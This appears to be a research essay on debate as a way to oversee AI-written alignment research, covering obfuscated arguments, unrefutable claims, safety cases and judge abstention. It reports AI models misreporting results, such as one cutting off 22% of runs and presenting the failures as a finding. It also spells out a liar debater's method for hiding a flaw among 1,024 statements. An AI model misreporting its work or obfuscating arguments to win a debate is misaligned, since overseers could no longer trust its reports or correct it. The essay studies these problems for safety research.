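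Another newer model, Fable 5.1, presented one change as its main innovation, although the change contributed little to the score. Critics usually show this by running the method again without the change (an ablation), which takes at least one more training run.

Epoch has also tested models on tasks from its own work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The limit and the empty answers are enough to refute that finding. Someone would have to repeat the runs with a higher limit to learn how many would have succeeded.

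*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A critic can show that an idea is old by citing earlier work. Proving that a report emphasises the wrong finding is much harder, and a critic may only be able to write a better report and hope that the judge sees the difference. The models often failed to see such differences and preferred their own output to better human work.

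| How a critic could show the fault | Examples |
|---|---|
| Point to a passage in the paper | Hand-picked traits; a general conclusion from a few failed signals (Kirgis and colleagues) |
| Point to the logs or settings | Unreported reruns (Owen and Bye); a limit that cut off 22% of runs (Hong and colleagues) |
| Run a new experiment | A rival method with the same training budget (Kirgis and colleagues) |
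| Appeal to expert judgment | A result that doesn't matter much (Kirgis and colleagues); the wrong choice of key findings (Hong) |

The samples are far too small to estimate a rate. Kirgis and colleagues made five runs, and the original authors graded only two of the resulting papers, knowing that an AI system had written them. Owen and Bye's main result comes from two models and one task. Epoch's October test gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

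If the two graded papers and the two write-ups of training methods were a random sample, and a critic could refute every false claim in all four, as many as 53% of such write-ups could still contain an unrefutable claim. At that rate, a random sample of four would contain no unrefutable claims about 5% of the time.

### What a safety case based on debate assumes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by producing false results. They don't think anyone could yet make the argument convincing, and they wrote the sketch partly to show what evidence is missing.

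In their scenario, developers send the system questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days, not counting the time needed to run experiments. The system works on them for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. A separate copy of the system, which can't run code, helps the developers plan research.

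Debate is part of the training. The developers reward the system according to how well it does in debates, using rules meant to make honesty the best strategy. The safety case then makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps that fraction small.
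4. The company can tolerate that many errors.

In Buhl and colleagues' argument, the company has to keep the rate of false research results low but doesn't have to catch each one. If refutations are missing, which part of the argument fails depends on why they are missing.

First, they assume that a debater can't win with an obfuscated argument. They rely on prover-estimator debate for this, which returns no answer when the argument for a conclusion is unstable. If that happened on most alignment questions, the company's system would be honest but of little use.

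Claims that need new experiments to refute also cast doubt on the assumption that the human judgments at the bottom of a debate reliably reward correct answers. Suppose a debate comes down to whether a training method would work on a model ten times larger. A person could only guess, so training would reward whichever answer sounded more likely. The system could run some experiments in its data centre before the debate, but not one that takes three months or requires a model nobody has built.

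The third claim depends on how quickly people discover errors. In the analysis that Buhl and colleagues use, the bound on the total harm from errors is proportional to the delay before retraining, and retraining can correct a mistake only after someone discovers it. If the company could normally retrain after a week, but a certain kind of false result takes 12 weeks to discover, the bound for those results would be 12 times as large.

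The harm also depends on which answers are wrong. If 1% of 1,000 research results are false and the ten errors are scattered among minor questions, they will do the company little harm. The harm could be much greater if all ten are claims that a safety test will work on the next model, and the company releases that model because of them. False claims without a refutation are the most likely to survive training, so we shouldn't expect the remaining errors to be spread evenly. Buhl and colleagues limit their case to settings where a few mistakes can do only a little damage, and a company would have to show that this still holds for research that guides its decisions about stronger models.

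### Is checking easier than producing?

How serious these problems are depends on how well people can evaluate alignment research. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, compares alignment research with three other kinds of work in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). The first is work where progress means a higher number on an agreed measure, such as a benchmark score. The second is ordinary empirical science, which takes more judgment to evaluate, although scientists have long experience of doing so. The third is conceptual work, such as philosophy or forecasting the effects of future technology, where few experiments can settle disputes and it is often unclear who is right.

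Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is empirical and that people can evaluate this part roughly as they evaluate other sciences. He is more worried about the conceptual part. Some of the most important questions concern what a powerful system would do if it had a real chance to escape human control, and nobody can safely test that directly. He suggests that AI systems could first speed up the empirical work, which might produce better tools for evaluating the conceptual work. He also suggests that people can examine how a system reached its answer as well as the answer itself.

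Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, was more optimistic in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who had argued that people wouldn't be able to verify an AI system's contributions to alignment. Christiano thought this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking work is much easier than producing it in practically every field of research and development.

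This is compatible with his work with Barnes on obfuscated arguments. A developer who receives a hundred results can use some good ones whose support is easy to verify and ignore the rest, without refuting the bad ones. That works well if the developer needs a better training method and any of several would do, but less well if the developer has to know whether a particular model is safe. In that case, nobody may be able to check the only available answer.

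The 2026 case studies partly support each side. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the original authors could review the agents' work in days. This seems to support Christiano, but they could review it so quickly partly because they had already spent months on the same question for their own papers. A company that asks an AI system a question nobody has studied won't have such reviewers.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at doing it. The agent's own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but this is weak evidence of good judgment, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

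Outside alignment, automated checking has improved very quickly. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how many errors AI models find in papers that evaluate public policies. In July 2026, the best models found 99% of the errors, up from about 30% eighteen months earlier and five in six in February. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell by a factor of roughly 90 in a year.

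These results favour Christiano's view for the kinds of error the benchmark covers. Those errors come from a list of recognised types, so an expert knew how to describe each one. The benchmark can't show how well a model would handle a doubtful assumption about future AI systems. The 99% figure also excludes false alarms, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured separately with an earlier model.

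A fairer test would include both good and bad work. Researchers could collect 100 AI-written results, half confirmed by later experiments and half contradicted by them, and give reviewers two days with each result but no access to the later evidence. If reviewers sorted 90 of them correctly, that would add much support to Christiano's view. If they did that well on measured improvements but little better than chance on claims about stronger models, Carlsmith's distinction would look more important.

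The claims about stronger models could come from old research. Many safety papers from 2023 tested methods on models much weaker than today's best, and researchers could repeat those tests on current models to see which findings still hold. The reviewers couldn't already know the answers, and such reviewers may be hard to find in such a small field.

Conceptual arguments are the hardest to test this way, because there may be no later experiment that shows who was right. Researchers could instead ask two groups of experts to assess the same arguments separately and then discuss their differences. If the groups usually came to agree after one of them pointed to a specific flaw, that would support Christiano's view. If they understood each other's objections and still disagreed, that would support Carlsmith's view and suggest that a judge listening to the same exchange would have little basis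 for a decision.

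## The argument that unrefutable claims dominate the hardest questions

Conceptual claims about AI safety are hard to check, and according to one argument, this is why they are among the claims on which developers most want help. Tests, proof checkers and quick reading settle the questions that are easy to check, so developers need debate only for the rest. But no easy check can settle a question that depends on an unrefutable claim, because the check would itself be a short refutation. Such questions therefore make up a larger share of those left for debate, which can't settle them either.

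Suppose a company has 1,000 questions, and 100 of them (10%) depend on an unrefutable claim. (These numbers are invented.) Easy checks settle 95% of the other 900, which leaves 45. The company then takes the remaining 145 questions to debate, so the share that depends on an unrefutable claim rises from 10% to 100/145, or about 69%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the two starting figures. This table shows the share of the remaining questions that depend on an unrefutable claim.

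| Share among all questions | Checks settle 50% of the others | Checks settle 80% | Checks settle 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |

If easy checks settle 95% of the questions that unrefutable claims don't decide, unrefutable claims will decide more than half of the remaining questions only when they decide more than about 4.8% of all questions. Even if they decide 100 of 1,000 questions, debate could still settle the 45 others that the checks missed, cutting the number of open questions from 145 to 100, but the company wouldn't know which 45 those were.

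Recent work on people checking AI output makes similar arguments. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, accepts that checking takes less work than producing where a limited check exists, but argues that AI is most useful for tasks that have no such check, such as research-level argument. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), on research delegated to AI agents, argues that the tasks most worth delegating are the hardest to verify. Both arguments concern one person checking alone, without an opponent who looks for mistakes.

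*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect. Developers train AI systems to produce research that people approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. Suppose a system makes 100 false claims, and reviewers would catch 90 of them. If training removes nine-tenths of the claims reviewers would catch and none of the others, 19 false claims remain, including the 10 that reviewers miss. The research contains far fewer false claims, but the share that reviewers miss has risen from 10% to 53%.

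An error that reviewers miss may still have a short refutation. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that puts a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) in a file called "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human reviewer might not think to look for this, but a critic who did would only need to point to the file name.

### The physics debates of 2020

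The best-known evidence that debate could fail on a wide range of questions comes from Barnes and Christiano. In their experiments, people debated physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, in front of judges who knew less physics. Barnes and Christiano recruited the judges online and kept those who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

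The debates had a fixed structure. Each debater supported an answer with several smaller claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the debate continued on one disputed claim until the judge could assess it. A liar could defeat this structure with the following method:

1. Choose a smaller claim that would probably be true if the liar's answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true even though the answer is wrong.
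2. Argue that the smaller claim is true and that it implies the answer.
3. Defend each of those two statements in the same way, with new smaller claims.

Barnes and Christiano show why this works with an example from logic. Let F be the false answer and A a statement that both debaters consider 50% likely. The liar asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The honest debater knows that F is false but not whether A is, so can't tell which assertion to attack.

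The liar then defends A using another uncertain statement, B, by asserting "if B, then A" and "if the first statement is true, then A". If A is false, exactly one of these two statements is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. The liar defends "if A, then F" in the same way, which gives four statements. Exactly one of the four is false, and each has a one in four chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 statements, and an honest debater who challenges one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the false one.

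As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they studied, and a judge couldn't distinguish it from an honest one. In the examples they published, the only apparent way to find the flaw was to go through every statement.

Honest arguments didn't look very different. Some already had about 30 statements when less than half of the argument was written down, and one mistake could ruin the whole argument. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a statement to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. They had to be this confident because the arguments were so long. If errors are independent, a judge who is 96% sure of each of 30 statements should be only 29% sure that they are all true, compared with 74% for a judge who is 99% sure of each.

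These results concern what a liar can construct, not how often such arguments arise when nobody is trying to build one or how often a trained AI system would find them. According to a reply to a reader's question, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The method was also less clearly useful in debates without a fixed structure, where liars already had simpler tactics, such as ambiguity and changing the subject.

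Barnes has since suggested reasons the problem might be rare. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she wrote that the method may not work for arbitrary claims, and that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics. They might have relied more on independent lines of evidence, so that no single mistake would matter much.

Each of the false physics arguments also contained a flaw, so they weren't strictly unrefutable, even though nobody could locate the flaws. The questions could be checked in other ways too. Someone could probably settle a question about a ball on a string by swinging one. The experiments therefore suggest that a liar can obscure fairly ordinary questions, which is a problem for debate but doesn't show that claims without short refutations are especially common in hard questions.

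Barnes and Christiano hold a view close to that. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough for debate to verify. They argue that experts are often entitled to 90% confidence in an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. For example, a doctor may recognise a disease after seeing hundreds of cases but have no short argument for the diagnosis. This is plausible, but they don't say what share of important decisions they mean.

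In 2025 Barnes mentioned Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without any human translations. The model may learn what a word means from patterns across millions of sentences. If an opponent proposes a different meaning, there may be no single sentence that shows which is right. Barnes added that cases like this may be relatively rare.

### Other reasons why people need debate

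Questions may often reach debate because there are too many of them to check, whereas the selection argument assumes they reach it because they are hard to check. Suppose AI agents make 9,600 changes to a company's code every day, and a programmer could review any one of them in an hour. Twenty programmers working eight hours each have 160 hours in total, or one minute per change. The company might use debate to show the programmer which line to check in that minute, even if every faulty change had a one-line refutation.

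A supervisor may also lack expertise. *Ascertaining Learning* describes a student who can state the formal definition of a limit but can't use it, and who may therefore struggle to check an AI-written proof that relies on it. A critic could still point to an error in the proof, but might have to do some teaching to explain it.

In other cases the data are missing, as with the untested battery additive. Easy checks don't settle these questions, but a company that counted them as unrefutable might give up on ones that a few months of testing would answer.

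The limited evidence on whether harder questions are harder to check is mixed. Readers judged that the hard QuALITY questions about short stories needed long stretches of text only slightly more often than the easy ones.

By contrast, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a strong correlation between how accurately AI models solved a type of task and how accurately they checked other solutions to it, so tasks that were harder to solve also tended to be harder to check. There were exceptions, such as Sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve. Checking a recalled fact, however, takes much the same knowledge as recalling it.

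The paper also lists matrix multiplication among the tasks where checking offers no shortcut. Debate does offer one, though a model that checks by redoing the calculation may not have it. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices in the ordinary way takes a million multiplications of individual numbers. If the answer is wrong, a critic can point to one wrong entry, and the judge needs only 100 of those multiplications to confirm the mistake.

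A claim can be hard to confirm but easy to refute. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives the example of a claim that a program has no security vulnerabilities, which may take a full audit to verify. If the claim is false, one working attack refutes it.

The same paper examined questions that AI systems answer through long web searches, such as which video game fits a list of clues. Finding the game may take hundreds of searches, but once someone names it, a few more are enough to check its release year and the other clues. Most of the questions were easier to check than to answer, and the gap was larger for harder questions. But benchmark designers need answers they can grade, so these questions are probably easier to check than the ones a company would use debate to answer.

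Mathematics provides the clearest cases of very hard questions whose answers are easy to check. Many of the results that OpenAI posted in October 2026 came with Lean proofs that a computer can check. In theory, too, an extremely complex problem can require little of the judge. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume all-powerful debaters and prove that the amount the judge must read grows only logarithmically for every problem that debate can efficiently decide.

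These examples show that the hardest questions are not the same set as the questions that remain after easy checks, but they don't refute the arithmetic. When a proof checker removes hard theorems from the company's list, the share of unrefutable claims among the remaining questions rises. The selection argument is therefore better supported for the remaining questions than for hard questions in general.

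Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. People can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, for example, even though nobody can write down exact criteria for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is also systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about the next. Breaking such a task into parts may not help enough, because some of the parts will need the same kind of judgment.

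### Putting the burden of proof on the claimant

One reply to the selection argument is that the judge doesn't have to believe a claim just because nobody has refuted it. The rules could require whoever makes a claim to prove it. Prover-estimator debate works roughly this way, because the debater who proposes an argument gains nothing on average if neither side can locate the flaw. Barnes agreed in 2025 that a judge can always stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, but she considers it unsolved how to keep the honest arguments that look the same.

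A stricter rule would make both debaters write out their whole argument in terms the judge can follow, and then let each quote the other's text. A reader suggested this to Barnes and Christiano, and the reply was that it works only when the argument is short enough to write down. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an earlier protocol of this kind would require an AI system that submits a code change to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

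Either rule has a drawback because refuting a claim means proving it false. Whenever a false claim has no short refutation, its denial is a true claim with no short proof. If nobody can briefly refute "this novel is cheerful on the whole", nobody can briefly prove that the novel isn't cheerful on the whole. A judge who demands a short proof will reject both the claim and its denial.

That is acceptable when there is a safe course of action that depends on neither. For example, a company can hold back a new model until someone shows that it is safe. Suppose 20 models come up for release, 18 safe and two dangerous, and nobody can prove which are which. The rule blocks all 20, which prevents two dangerous releases but causes 18 unnecessary delays. This is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than nine times as much harm as an unnecessary delay.

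Other decisions have no safe default. If engineers disagree about whether a dam will survive a flood and neither side has a short proof, the choice of who bears the burden of proof decides the outcome before the debate starts. The judge must order an evacuation if the burden is on those who say the dam will hold, and must let people stay if it is on those who say it will fail.

### Rejecting arguments that depend on one fragile step

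The protocols with sensitivity limits reject an argument if a few small errors could reverse its conclusion. Li and colleagues defend this restriction as natural, since people should be suspicious of any argument that relies on imprecise human judgments but needs nearly all of them to be right. The restriction would block the 1,024-statement argument, in which one false statement is enough to make the conclusion wrong.

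It would also block a correct argument that needs all of its 1,024 steps. If the argument is a mathematical proof, a computer may be able to check it. But no proof checker can handle an equally long argument about, say, why a company's accounts are sound, so the true conclusion is lost unless the honest debater can support it another way.

Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. Suppose 11 studies each have a 20% chance of pointing the wrong way. If their errors are independent, the chance that six or more are wrong is only about 1.2%, so an argument from the majority is robust. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they haven't resolved whether most questions have such arguments in practice, and ask whether a judge could even tell that three pieces of evidence are independent.

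If all 11 studies rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 20% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem in research by AI agents, which share training data and methods. In their example, ten papers suggest that a new model isn't scheming, but all may depend on the same theory of how models behave. An opponent who notices can expose this weakness in one sentence. If nobody notices, the argument passes a robustness test it should have failed.

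The judges' own errors can be correlated too. Asked about biased judges, Irving said that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. If judges share that optimism, ten separate judgments that a scheme looks promising would be much weaker evidence than they seem.

Researchers could test how often stable arguments are available. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggested asking whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the proof, but not the judge. Since there may be several correct proofs, the debaters would have to argue about which is the most natural, much as researchers argue about which experiment to run next. Pfau noted that it is unclear what independent evidence would look like in such arguments.

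### Letting the judge abstain

A judge who can't tell which side is right could decline to answer. In the example of 145 questions, suppose the judge correctly answers the 45 that have short refutations and guesses on the other 100. The judge will get about 95 right and 50 wrong. A judge who abstains on the 100 gets 45 right and none wrong. Abstaining loses about 50 correct answers, but these were lucky guesses that the company couldn't tell from the mistakes.

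Abstaining loses more when the judge has some real evidence. Suppose the honest side looks right on 70 of those 100 questions. Abstaining then gives up 70 correct answers to avoid 30 wrong ones, which would be a bad trade for minor decisions but a good one when a mistake could be disastrous.

Debaters could give probabilities instead, which would preserve some of that evidence. Barnes and Christiano warn that the scoring then has to change. If an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, a liar says 99.99%, and the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the liar wins 98 times in 100. They therefore score debaters on the evidence for their probabilities. With a logarithmic score, for example, the honest debater averages about −0.14 and the liar about −0.27, because the liar loses heavily the 2 times in 100 that the claim is false. But nobody can score a claim this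 way until someone finds out whether it was true, and with an unrefutable claim that may never happen.

A dishonest debater who expects to lose may also aim for abstention, and could get it by making an argument whose flaw nobody can find. If a trained system could do this as widely as Barnes and Christiano thought they could with their physics questions, the judge would abstain on questions that had good answers, and the abstention rate would depend more on the debater's skill than on the questions.

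The rules could discourage this by penalising whoever introduced the confusing argument. But an honest debater whose only argument is long and fragile would receive the same penalty, and would learn to abstain on true claims too. To use those claims, a developer would need a reason other than the debate to trust the system. Barnes and Christiano suggest looking for ways to trust what a model has learned from its data without verifying each answer. Bowkis and colleagues consider training on tasks that people can check and relying on good performance to carry over to those they can't, but without a way to check the harder tasks, nobody can directly measure whether it has.
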